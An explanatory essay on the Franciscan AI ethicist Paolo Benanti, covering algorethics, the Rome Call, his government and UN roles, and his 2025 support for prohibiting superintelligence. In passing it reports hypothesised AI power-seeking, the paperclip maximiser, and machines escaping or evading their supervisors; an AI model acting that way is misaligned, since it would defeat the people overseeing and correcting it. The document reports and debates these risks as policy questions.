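# Paolo Benanti: from "algorethics" to the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

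## Algorethics and the Rome Call: ethics built into the machine

Paolo Benanti is an Italian Franciscan friar, moral theologian and adviser to the Vatican on artificial intelligence (AI). He became known for "algorethics" (in Italian *algoretica*), his programme for turning ethical values into requirements for algorithms and their makers. He also helped draft the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary set of principles that Vatican officials, technology companies and public bodies signed in February 2020.

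After years of asking companies to build AI well, Benanti signed a much blunter statement in October 2025. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until certain conditions hold. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October.

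Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. The institute sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that equalled a competent professional at most desk work could count as AGI and still fall well short of superintelligence.

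### From engineering to moral theology

Benanti grew up in and around Rome, the son of a mechanical engineer and a science teacher, and studied engineering at Sapienza University. Studying engineering removed the mystique that machines had held for him. "I simply broke the magic," he told Horowitz (2024) in *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*. In 1999 he left to join the Third Order Regular, a Franciscan order. He studied theology in Assisi, became a priest in 2009 and completed a doctorate in moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in 2012. His prize-winning dissertation, *The Cyborg*, was about the human body in a "posthuman" age, when technology may alter people as well as give them tools.

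Benanti taught at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025, according to the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference*, and then moved to LUISS, a private university in Rome. He also teaches the ethics of technology at Seattle University. He does his Vatican work on AI mainly through the Pontifical Academy for Life, which studies bioethics and new technology for the Church. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then its president, made him a corresponding member in 2018 with specific responsibility for AI, and Pope Francis made him a full member in 2021. He advised Francis on AI and now advises Pope Leo XIV. He has held Italian government and United Nations appointments alongside these posts.

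### Algorethics against algocracy

The word *algoretica* combines the Italian words for "algorithm" and "ethics", and the Accademia della Crusca, Italy's language academy, lists it among its new words. ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, a recording of a talk by Benanti, dates the term's development from 2018 and describes a field of study concerned with transparency, biased data and accountability. Benanti usually means something more ambitious by the word, as is clearest from what he contrasted it with.

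In 2018 he published *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* ("Oracles: Between Algorethics and Algocracy"). Algocracy is rule by algorithm, in which automated systems make decisions about people that nobody can effectively question. The oracles of the title are algorithms that people turn to for direction. Benanti told Horowitz that Roman augurs looked for direction in the flight of birds, and that AI, drawing on people's physical, emotional and preference data, could take over the role. Some of this deference is voluntary. Media2000, an Italian magazine, reports his example of young people who find a partner through the dating app Tinder, which suggests to him that they trust an algorithm more than themselves. Compulsory deference is worse, because a person can argue with a clerk and appeal to the clerk's manager but can do little to challenge a score that nobody there can explain.

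Benanti's case for algorethics begins with the idea that human beings have always dealt with the world through tools, from chipped stone to the notebook. He calls this the "techno-human condition". He sees technology as part of human life and regularly describes it as a gift, but he denies that any tool is neutral. A tool changes what its users can do and how they see things. He counts language among the tools, which people use to make law and express moral duty, but also to lie and to construct enemies. Computers first extended human power over matter, in the moon landing and the atomic bomb. Now that machines handle language, he argues, they extend the power of some people over others.

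In Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, Benanti says that if a supermarket's till software fails, the supermarket becomes a warehouse. The shelves are still full, but it no longer functions as a shop. The more intelligent software becomes, the more of reality it defines in this way. A value that exists only in a statute or a code of conduct has no effect on what a program does next, so somebody has to translate it into a form the program can process. SIR's *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, an interview with Benanti for an Italian Catholic news agency, describes this as a need for new criteria, categories and languages.

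Benanti was more direct on a podcast quoted in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*. He argued that if a machine can give or deny someone a bank loan, or a constitutional right in a courtroom, it must do more than execute code. It must also "understand human-produced ethical value", so the moral law "has to be computable in an algorithmical way".

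In practice, Benanti asks designers to build machines that can doubt. When a system cannot establish that it is protecting the human value at stake, it should stop and refer the decision to a person. Engineers call this "human in the loop", a phrase Benanti used as the title of a 2022 book.

He also does not think that good engineering is enough. In 2023 he told an audience of Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders that a weapon is no less dangerous for being well designed, and that a driver who knows the brakes work still has to decide where to go. So by then at the latest, algorethics included the question of what a machine is for, as well as the better-known question of how to build it.

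Eugenio Mazzarella, in *Le illusioni della continuità uomo-macchina (e dell'algoretica)*, a 2025 philosophical article, distinguishes two versions of algorethics. In the strong version, engineers write moral values into an algorithm, which then exercises moral judgement of its own. In the version he finds more plausible, human beings take responsibility for designing, managing and controlling algorithms for human ends, much as they must with nuclear power or biotechnology. He rejects the strong version because machines, in his view, simulate behaviour without consciousness or intention, so they cannot bear any moral responsibility. He also sees a practical difficulty, since values change over time and people disagree about them. He asks which committee would later replace the values programmers install today, and what would happen if a system with real moral agency refused the replacement.

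Benanti's talk of machines that "understand" values is open to this criticism. His rule about doubt mostly avoids it, since the rule leaves the moral judgement to a person. The problem of updating is harder to avoid, because even a simple cut-off score in a bank's software fixes in place the values someone held when they chose it.

### The loan that the machine refuses

Benanti's loan example helps show why "computable values" is a less simple idea than it sounds. A credit-scoring system typically compares the applicant's income, existing debts and repayment history with the records of past borrowers to produce a score. The bank then uses the score to approve or refuse the loan, or to set the interest rate.

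Bias can enter an algorithm through the data used to train it. Curcuruto and Inturri (2024), in *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei consumatori vulnerabili nell’accesso al credito*, trace discrimination in consumer credit to the people who used to assess applications, and note that lenders have used automated processing since the 1980s as a result. But a model trained on the old files also learns from those people's decisions. If loan officers used to turn away applicants from one district, the files contain few repayments from that district, and nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Deleting ethnicity or sex from the data only partly helps, because a postcode or an occupation can carry much of the same information.

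Somebody then has to define a fair result in numbers. Mireille Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture*, a talk to a conference on AI in finance, held that what matters is incomputable, but that people can still make it computable in different ways, with different consequences. To compute justice, a designer needs a stand-in for it, such as equality of outcomes. Her point is probably the most useful correction to Benanti's phrase. He is right that a bank can build a value into a scoring system, but it can do so only by choosing one of several measurable substitutes for that value.

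The substitutes conflict. Suppose that 200 people apply for loans, 100 from each of two groups, that 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay, and that the bank has a model that predicts repayment perfectly. If the bank lends to everyone who would repay, it treats all creditworthy applicants alike but approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other. If it instead makes the same 130 loans at equal approval rates, it must approve 65 people in each group. Fifteen creditworthy people in the first group then go without loans, fifteen people in the second take on debts that they will not repay, and the share of correct decisions falls from 100% to 85%. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) says more generally that each fairness metric rests on different assumptions, and that a lender that builds in a given level of fairness may lose accuracy, which is awkward for a business whose main priority is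 profit.

The bank could call either policy impartial, and requiring values to be computable does not determine which it should choose. Algorethics can keep the choice from being hidden in the software, so that somebody at the bank has to make it knowingly, explain it to the person refused, and take responsibility for it.

To apply Benanti's rule about doubt here, the bank would add a second threshold. It would approve applicants above the upper score, refuse those below the lower one and send everyone in between to a loan officer. This protects people when the model's prediction is uncertain. It does little for someone refused with high confidence because of biased records, so the bank would also need to check its high-confidence refusals.

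### The Rome Call

The Rome Call began with a lecture on the ethics of AI that Benanti gave in 2017 at the Italian embassy to the Holy See, at an event organised by Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, who then ran the Vatican's culture department. Microsoft officials in the audience asked to stay in touch, as Horowitz recounts. The following year Benanti told Paglia that "something big is moving", and soon afterwards his Microsoft contacts asked him to help arrange a meeting between Pope Francis and Brad Smith, the company's president. When the two met in 2019, Benanti translated the technical terms. Francis did not at first realise what Microsoft did, and became more animated when the talk turned to what he could do to protect the vulnerable.

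The document that followed, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), uses Benanti's vocabulary. Its signatories promise to promote "algor-ethics" and to apply an "algor-ethical" vision from the start of each algorithm's development, which they call "ethics by design". They also propose a "duty of explanation" that covers a system's purpose and objectives as well as its decision criteria. Six principles spell out the commitment, and the right-hand column below applies each one to the loan.

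| Principle | Commitment in the 2020 text | What it could mean for the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | AI systems must, in principle, be explainable | Staff can tell applicants what drove a refusal |
| Inclusion | Makers of AI consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit | People with no credit history have some route to a loan |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI act responsibly and openly | A named person answers for the decision |
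| Impartiality | Nobody creates bias or acts on it | Staff compare results across groups and defend their fairness rule |
| Reliability | Systems work reliably | The score really does predict repayment |
| Security and privacy | Systems work securely and respect users' privacy | The bank guards financial data and limits what it collects |

The Call's wording is looser in some versions and stricter in others. The 2020 text requires systems to be explainable "in principle", which leaves companies plenty of discretion. *The call*, on the Rome Call's official website, requires AI systems to be "understandable to all" and replaces the principle of responsibility with accountability, under which someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. This version comes closest to Benanti's worry about algocracy.

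The first signatories, on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government, through its ministry of innovation. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* later announced a summit at which eight universities, including Notre Dame, would sign. Representatives of the Abrahamic faiths joined in 2023. The networking company Cisco signed in 2024, and Eastern religions were due to sign that summer. By then the RenAIssance foundation, which Pope Francis had set up, was promoting the Call under Benanti's leadership.

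Nobody enforces the Rome Call's principles. According to its website, signatories commit to "follow and comply with" them, but the 2020 text sets up no audit, complaints procedure or penalty, and no way to expel a company that violates them. At the launch, Fortune (2020) predicted that critics might call the document vague, impractical and lacking enforcement, as they had other AI charters. It also noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed, and that critics had accused the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that included Microsoft and IBM, of using its influence to weaken government regulation.

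The underlying suspicion is that voluntary principles let a company advertise its ethics while giving up very little. IBM gave this some support when it noted, in a presentation of the Call, that the six principles also appear in its corporate Principles for Trust and Transparency. If so, signing committed the company to little it had not already announced, though it did repeat the promise in front of the Vatican and the Italian state.

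The promoters have replied with uneven success. Smith told The Wall Street Journal (*Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, 2020) that Microsoft's signature affirmed its commitment to "a clear focus on ethical issues". That is unlikely to persuade a sceptic, since the worth of such a signature is what is in dispute. On the first anniversary, the FAO's director-general, Qu Dongyu, likewise declared his organisation "fully committed" in an FAO statement. Paglia's defence was more interesting because he did not claim that the Call restrained anyone. He said in Piccione's *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms* (2023) that algorethics should serve as "an orientation and guide" based on Catholic social teaching, not as an instrument of containment.

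Benanti told Creatori di Futuro that the Call takes no funding from signatories, because that would be a conflict of interest, and he has also said that Microsoft does not pay him. He presents the principles as a bridge that can ease dialogue between companies and public authorities, and says that the Call will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more. This claim is modest and easier to defend than Smith's. It also fits his view of the industry, since Horowitz reports that he does not believe it can regulate itself. The Call itself describes legal regulation as indispensable "in some cases" and supports new rules for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

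The Rome Call mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The nearest passage is in the introduction, where the authors hope for a future in which technology supports human beings and does not gradually replace them with machines that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human". The document includes one flat ban, on using AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable. Because the ban concerns how AI is used, it would apply to a crude scoring program as much as to the most capable system anyone could build.

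## Public office and early remarks on superintelligence, 2019 to mid-2025

Benanti faced questions about superintelligence long before he signed a statement against it. On 15 March 2019, he and the American writer James Barrat were due to speak at a conference in Rome on whether AI would end the human era. Barrat had written *Our Final Invention*, a book about the risks of superintelligence. In *Se l'intelligenza artificiale diventa Dio, teologi e scienziati a confronto a Roma*, a preview of the event for the newspaper La Stampa, Galeazzi (2019) reported that Benanti did not believe the end was near. Benanti said that humanity had already risked extinction through a much "stupider" technology, the atomic bomb.

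The comparison makes AI look less exceptional, but it does not make Barrat's fear absurd, because someone who thinks that people nearly destroyed themselves with a bomb already accepts that a technology can threaten the whole species.

Benanti's reasons for staying calm were partly religious. He said that a believer should not look at the future with fear. He recommended hope, charity and prudence, the last because the future is still open and depends on what people do. He also recalled Alfred Nobel, who invented dynamite to make miners safer and then saw armies use it. Information technology could also be turned to harmful uses, and Benanti thought an authority was needed to direct social conditions towards the common good, though he did not say what that authority should be able to forbid.

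### The interviews of 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the subject much less remote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk, that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A month later the Corriere della Sera asked Benanti whether he sided with Bill Gates, who praised AI's power, or with Musk, who wanted to stop everything for fear of extinction. He replied that both men were wrong to judge the phenomenon once and for all (Ottolina, 2023). A club has always been both a tool and a weapon, so in his view ethics means continuing to ask questions. No direct comment from him has been found on the letter or on the short statement about extinction risk that many AI scientists and executives signed that May.

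His answer to the Corriere is good evidence that he later changed his mind, since a prohibition looks a lot like a judgement made in advance. It is weaker evidence of what he thought of the letter, because the letter asked for a temporary pause and the interviewer offered him a choice between enthusiasm and stopping everything.

In the same interview he took seriously one of the technical worries behind the letter. He pointed to a note in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and read it as saying that such systems seem to develop a purpose of their own that resembles a desire for power and wealth. Computer scientists call this "agency", by which, Benanti said, they simply mean that they cannot fully control what the system does. He did not know the cause, but guessed that it might be an unwanted by-product of distilling information from data. He compared it to heroin, which chemists discovered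 in the same week as aspirin and first sold as a perfect medicine.

He was much more relaxed about AGI. He thought that talk of its first "sparks" probably described a flexible interface for many kinds of task, and he did not expect conscious machines, at least from present computers. He worried only that a machine might escape its makers' control, which it could do without being conscious. Popular accounts of superintelligence often confuse loss of control with consciousness.

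In November 2023, just after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Benanti told Panettiere (2023), of the newspaper Quotidiano Nazionale, that people should fear natural stupidity more than AI, because stupidity could turn a useful instrument into a deadly weapon. He also urged people to avoid catastrophism. He was answering a question about jobs, and his point was that higher productivity would not necessarily reduce employment, though out of context his remarks sound like a dismissal of extinction risk. He called the summit an important first step and said everyone now saw that such a powerful tool needed regulation, but nobody yet knew exactly how to regulate it.

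In December, Pisa (2023), of La Repubblica, asked Benanti whether he believed in AGI. Benanti called it a subject for fortune-tellers, adding that experts were divided and that some expected AGI within ten years. When Pisa asked how people would deal with it, he said they should already be trying to work out how much room a future AI might have to act outside human control.

This question anticipates the position he took in 2025, because the statement he signed then makes controllability one of its conditions for lifting the prohibition. By asking it, he could also take the danger seriously without predicting when AGI would arrive. But in 2023 he expected the answer to show people how to use the technology for everyone's good. He did not say what they should do if nobody could control such a system.

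He did accept that regulation could delay some technology. Speaking of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, he told Pisa that Europeans had to assess a product that might create risks before letting it enter their market. Assessment before release is a much milder demand than a ban on development, though both require the company to wait.

Two days after the Repubblica interview appeared, Vatican media asked Benanti, in *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023), about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity. He replied by distinguishing innovation from development. The pistol, the machine gun and the atomic bomb are successive innovations in warfare, he said, but nobody thinks the atomic bomb is morally better than the pistol. By development, he meant turning an innovation towards the common good.

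He then explained why machines with agency need unusually broad ethical limits. A person tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the house, and the robot adjusts its means as it goes, turning back when it hits a wall or reaches the stairs. A more capable machine has more means to choose from, and a good end does not justify every means. He said that only human beings should choose the ends, and that choosing them carelessly could have "catastrophic" results even if the machine were not conscious.

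In January 2024 he gave Agasso (2024), of La Stampa, a more extreme example, saying that a machine that makes paperclips and never stops could bring about the end of the planet. Benanti credited the idea to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but it is usually attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it to argue about superintelligence. The machine does harm without ill will, by applying great power without limit to a goal that is harmless in itself but leaves out everything else people value.

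Benanti concluded that a fast and tireless machine needs vigilance, and he returned to his rule about doubt. Both suit a bank's scoring program well enough, but Bostrom worried about a machine clever enough to evade its supervisors, and Benanti did not explain how vigilance would work against that.

### The commission on news and publishing

By then Benanti held two public appointments whose powers are easy to overestimate. In January 2024 he became chair of an Italian government commission on AI in news and publishing, replacing the 85-year-old Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister. The commission answered to the government's department for information and publishing, not to the one for digital transformation, and worked essentially as a think tank, as L'Indipendente explained in *La commissione algoritmi funzione guida e il suo oscuro perimetro di azione* (2024). Benanti was also a member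 of a separate commission that worked on Italy's national AI strategy.

On 18 January he described the work to the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the public broadcaster. The transcript, the Parlamento italiano's *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), records three main concerns. Publishers might produce news without journalists. AI companies might take revenue from the publishers who pay for reporting, the complaint behind The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. And large platforms already select and distribute news without the legal responsibilities of a publisher.

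Benanti illustrated his view that no technology is neutral with a story about the New York planner Robert Moses. In the story, which historians dispute, Moses built the bridges on the road to Jones Beach too low for buses, so that only people with cars could reach the beach. He wanted citizens to learn to spot the equivalent of those bridges in software.

Benanti doubted that watermarks, the hidden marks that identify machine-made material, would always work against false content, because companies can move abroad and forgers can get round them. He suggested that whoever distributes such content should have to respond quickly when an authority asks for its removal, and he described this as a duty rather than ethical self-regulation. The proposal was firmer than the voluntary commitments in the Rome Call, but it covered only one industry.

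The Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione took evidence from publishers, journalists, Google, Meta and Microsoft between November 2023 and January 2024. Its report, *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, proposed that AI developers keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content they use for training. It also recommended time-stamping editorial content, so that readers could check where an article came from and who was responsible for it, and asking platforms to adopt policies against manipulated material before elections. Beyond publishing, it proposed a national authority or agency to guide the development and regulation of AI in Italy.

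Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary responsible for publishing, told Adnkronos in 2024 that the government had incorporated the report into the AI bill then before the Senate. The bill covered copyright, labelling and a new deepfake offence. Neither the report's proposals nor Benanti's evidence to parliament dealt with superintelligence.

### The United Nations and an agency with powers

The subject did come up in Benanti's other office, his seat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. António Guterres convened the body for twelve months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Benanti was its only Italian member.

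*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN body's final report, made seven recommendations, none of which would have created a body with the power to order a company to stop building anything. An independent scientific panel would survey AI's capabilities and risks each year, governments would meet twice a year to discuss policy, and a standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and ways to evaluate AI systems. The members also proposed a training network and a global fund for countries that lack computing power and expertise, a framework for sharing training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect the rest.

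The members discussed a stronger institution but decided not to recommend one for the time being. They wrote that states might need an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of systems that nobody could control or contain, and any sign of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of the day. They also cited restrictions on human cloning as an example of the kind of red line, or outright ban, that AI research might one day need.

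They warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, yet their triggers included signs that the threat was already emerging. As a compromise, they proposed that experts keep watch. They took no side in the larger dispute, saying they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely. When they mentioned people who feared extinction, they cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk in a footnote.

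Benanti was one of many authors, and the report represented a majority consensus in which members did not have to agree with every point, so it does not prove that he favoured red lines in 2024. He had, however, spent a year in a group that treated uncontrollable AI and superintelligence as possible grounds for much stronger powers.

Benanti was pessimistic about enforcement. In *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, an interview published in February 2025 but conducted some time earlier, Heuer (2025) asked him whether the world needed something like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Benanti doubted that the treaty really worked, but said that "something is better than nothing". He thought enforcement was the hard part, because there is no global police force and every country has its autonomy. Speaking from his experience on the UN body, he said "we have no solution".

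### The dangers he put first

When interviewers in these years asked about the largest risks of AI, Benanti usually talked about harms that existing systems could cause. When Heuer asked about existential risks, he talked about language. People pass on culture through language, he argued, so anyone who can "hack" language can also hack knowledge and belief. AI, he said, mixes fields of knowledge that modern scholarship had kept apart and delivers the result like an oracle. Heuer then asked him to assume that some form of super AI had arrived. Benanti answered that people might make an idol of a machine whose solutions they could not understand. He considered machine consciousness hypothetical and thought the effects of AI on labour, equality and access to energy and water were more urgent.

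Benanti worried about manipulation chiefly because of what it could do to democracy. He told the Italian parliament that about four billion people were due to vote in 2024 and that deepfakes could mislead them. In May 2024, he described a slower danger in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*. Smartphones had given individuals computing power, but AI was moving it back to remote data centres that a few companies control. He recalled that smartphones had seemed to help democracy during the Arab Spring but to threaten it by the time of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In between, without global regulation, a few large companies had taken over the digital space. He expected AI to have similar effects if so few companies continued to control it.

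He also objected to how companies made the systems. He told Vatican media that many of the people who had graded ChatGPT's answers to train it were underpaid workers in very poor parts of the world. In January 2024 he complained to the Associated Press that the West was extracting "cognitive resources" from the global South. He said in the same interview that regulation should keep AI compatible with democracy, which he called a fragile system, rather than limit AI's development.

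He took much the same position in July 2025, when he spoke to Tews (2025) for *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He said there is no good or bad technology, only technology that redistributes power once it enters society. He proposed a "cognitive right" to know when a machine is trying to influence one's behaviour. A diabetic might welcome a program that prompts her to take her insulin, but the same kind of influence over where she lives or works would be more serious. "It's not a matter of allowing or preventing some kind of technology," he said.

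Less than four months later, he signed a statement that called for preventing superintelligence. In July he had been discussing programs whose value depends on where people use them and whether they consent, and his rule makes good sense for those. It is harder to apply to a system that nobody can control, because people would no longer decide how to use it.

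## The Vatican appeal and the October statement

Benanti had backed almost the same demand about six weeks before he signed the institute's statement. On 12 September 2025, a working group at the Vatican, with Benanti as its scientific coordinator, issued "Fraternity in the Age of AI", an appeal to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders. Among other things, the appeal called for a halt to the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public consented.

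### The working group in Rome

The group met during the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, a Vatican-sponsored event inspired by Pope Francis's encyclical *Fratelli tutti*. One of the 15 roundtables held around Rome that day was on AI, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025). Riccardo Luna, the Italian journalist who coordinated the group, said the appeal came out of a 100-day process that the Fratelli Tutti Foundation launched after Leo's election in May. His account appears in LeggeZero's newsletter issue *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), whose author also helped draft the appeal.

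Counting back 100 days from 12 September gives early June, so the project was probably under way in July, when Benanti told Tews that the question was not whether to allow or prevent a technology. It is unclear when he joined the project, but he may already have been involved when he spoke to Tews.

*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists eighteen people who drafted the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three computer scientists who had already warned that people might lose control of advanced AI. The group also included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the musician will.i.am and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Hinton and Harari followed the September sessions online.

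Other members had different priorities. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, studies how AI systems harm minorities and other vulnerable people. In Trinity's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), she welcomed the appeal but spoke about mass surveillance and the use of AI "to power genocide", and did not mention superintelligence. The investor Cornelius Boersch had expected the group to talk mostly about medicine, productivity and education, but in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* he recalled that the risks dominated the discussion, including the possible threat to humanity's existence. He did not agree with every recommendation, and he remembered lively arguments about defence.

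The members also argued about the word "superintelligence". LeggeZero describes them going through the draft line by line, cutting adjectives, disputing commas and debating what new terms such as this one meant, but the newsletter does not record who took which side. The published English text, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, refers to "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence" ("agentic" means able to pursue goals by their own actions) and attributes the name "superintelligence" to "many in the AI research community". This wording has some marks of a compromise, since it allowed a member who disliked the term to sign a text that used it.

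### From principles to a treaty

The appeal lists eleven "principles and red lines" without marking which are which. Several could have gone into the Rome Call with little change, such as the principles that developers should put safety, transparency and ethics at the centre of their designs and that people and institutions should answer for what their systems do. Others concern power and resources, such as monopolies over AI's benefits, the energy and water that data centres use, and reckless competition between companies or countries.

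The Vatican appeal says AI systems must never make life-or-death decisions, whether in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts, and must never be granted legal personhood. It also calls for a right to live free of AI. LeggeZero explains that this right could oblige public bodies and companies to offer essential services without AI, and to avoid penalising anyone who chooses them.

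The clause on superintelligence comes under the principle that AI must be "a tool, not an authority". It states that building uncontrollable systems or delegating too many decisions is morally unacceptable and must be prohibited by law. It concludes that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until both scientists and the public are satisfied. This makes it less absolute than the clause on life-or-death decisions, under which a hospital could never hand such a decision to a machine, however well the machine performed.

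To enforce all this, the authors ask for a binding international treaty and an independent oversight institution "with enforcement powers". The Italian text, *Fraternità nell'era dell'IA* (2025), specifies powers to coerce and impose sanctions. LeggeZero suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for a body that could inspect large AI laboratories and check that none had crossed agreed risk thresholds. The IAEA is a better model for inspection than for punishment, because it can report violations but depends on the UN Security Council for serious penalties. The appeal also does not specify what inspectors would measure.

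Even so, this was a large step beyond the Rome Call, which could not be enforced, and beyond the UN advisory body, which had decided in 2024 not to recommend such an agency for the time being. Benanti had told Heuer that nobody had a solution to the problem of enforcement. The text he now coordinated demanded a solution but did not explain how to persuade the governments and companies in the race to accept it.

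### The October statement

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. (Its press release is now dated 27 March 2026, but AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported the launch on the day.) The statement is one sentence, in which the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until the idea had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that developers would carry it out "safely and controllably".

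A short introduction above the sentence says the institute aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This would let people who already have doubts see that others share them. The introduction also lists the worries behind the statement, which range from people losing their economic role, freedom or dignity to national security risks and human extinction. A signatory could hold any one of these worries without the others, so Benanti's signature does not show whether he feared extinction.

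More than 700 people had signed by the day of the launch, AFP reported. Besides Bengio, Hinton and Russell, they included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Hardin also names the former Irish president Mary Robinson and two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. By the end of October the total was almost 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

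Later signature counts conflict. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected through the same petition. The Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 in its list of open letters and has not explained the difference.

Russell denied that the signatories were asking for a ban in the ordinary sense. Hardin quotes him as calling the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction. He has a point, because the prohibition would end once the conditions were met. But no AI company could meet those conditions alone, since they depend on the agreement of other scientists and the approval of the public. A company applying for a licence to sell a drug, by comparison, can run the trials and submit the results itself.

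### Comparing the two texts

The table compares the appeal's clause on superintelligence, in the English text quoted above, with the October sentence. The rows on definition and enforcement draw on the text around each clause.

| | Fraternity appeal, 12 September | Superintelligence statement, 22 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | Development "should not be allowed until" the conditions hold | "A prohibition", "not lifted before" the conditions hold |
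| Scientific condition | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | The same eleven words |
| Public condition | "clear and broad public consent" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Reason | Uncontrollable systems are "morally unacceptable" | None in the sentence itself; the introduction lists concerns |
| What counts as superintelligence | Agentic technology that could surpass human intelligence | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
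| Enforcement | A binding treaty and an oversight institution | None specified |

The wordings in the first row differ more in tone than in effect. "Prohibition" sounds harsher than "should not be allowed", but the appeal had just stated that the law must prohibit uncontrollable systems, and either wording would stop a laboratory from going ahead. Anyone who had accepted the September clause had little reason to reject the October one as too severe.

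The public condition did change, from consent to buy-in. Consent is a permission that people can withhold, whereas buy-in is closer to support, which a company might win through advertising. Neither text specifies who would measure public opinion, in which countries, or how large a majority would be enough. The institute published a poll of American adults with its statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that about 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The first group might withhold consent even if every scientist were satisfied.

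The definitions also differ, including within the institute's own material. The press release sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the introduction to the statement describes companies aiming at "essentially all". A system that outperformed every human at 60% of such tasks would meet only the first definition. The appeal is vaguer and does not specify whose intelligence the technology must surpass, or at how many tasks.

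Versions of the appeal also differ. The English text in the table requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, but *Fraternità nell'era dell'IA* ("possano essere realizzate") and a second English version, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, require a consensus that it *can* be. A consensus about what can be done is easier to reach, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would use it.

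The eleven shared words are too close to be a coincidence, but they do not show who wrote them. Tegmark took part in the September meeting, and his colleague William Jones also attended, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI at the Vatican* reports. At least six of the appeal's eighteen drafters, including Benanti, later signed the October statement. Tegmark may have brought the phrase to Rome from his institute or taken it back from there, or another member may have proposed it. The institute's list of open letters dates the statement 22 September, ten days after the appeal. That date could be a clerical error or the day the institute settled the text. As scientific coordinator, Benanti is answerable for the clause, but his title does not show that he wrote it.

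### Whose position it was

Benanti's job made his signature newsworthy. The institute's press release called him "Papal AI Advisor", and AFP described him as the Vatican's AI expert. Nothing in the statement or the release indicates that he signed on anyone's behalf but his own, though these labels could suggest that the Vatican had endorsed the prohibition. The Fraternity appeal was more closely connected to the Vatican, whose institutions hosted and promoted the meeting. The appeal nevertheless came from a self-described "independent roundtable", which addressed the Pope as someone it hoped to persuade.

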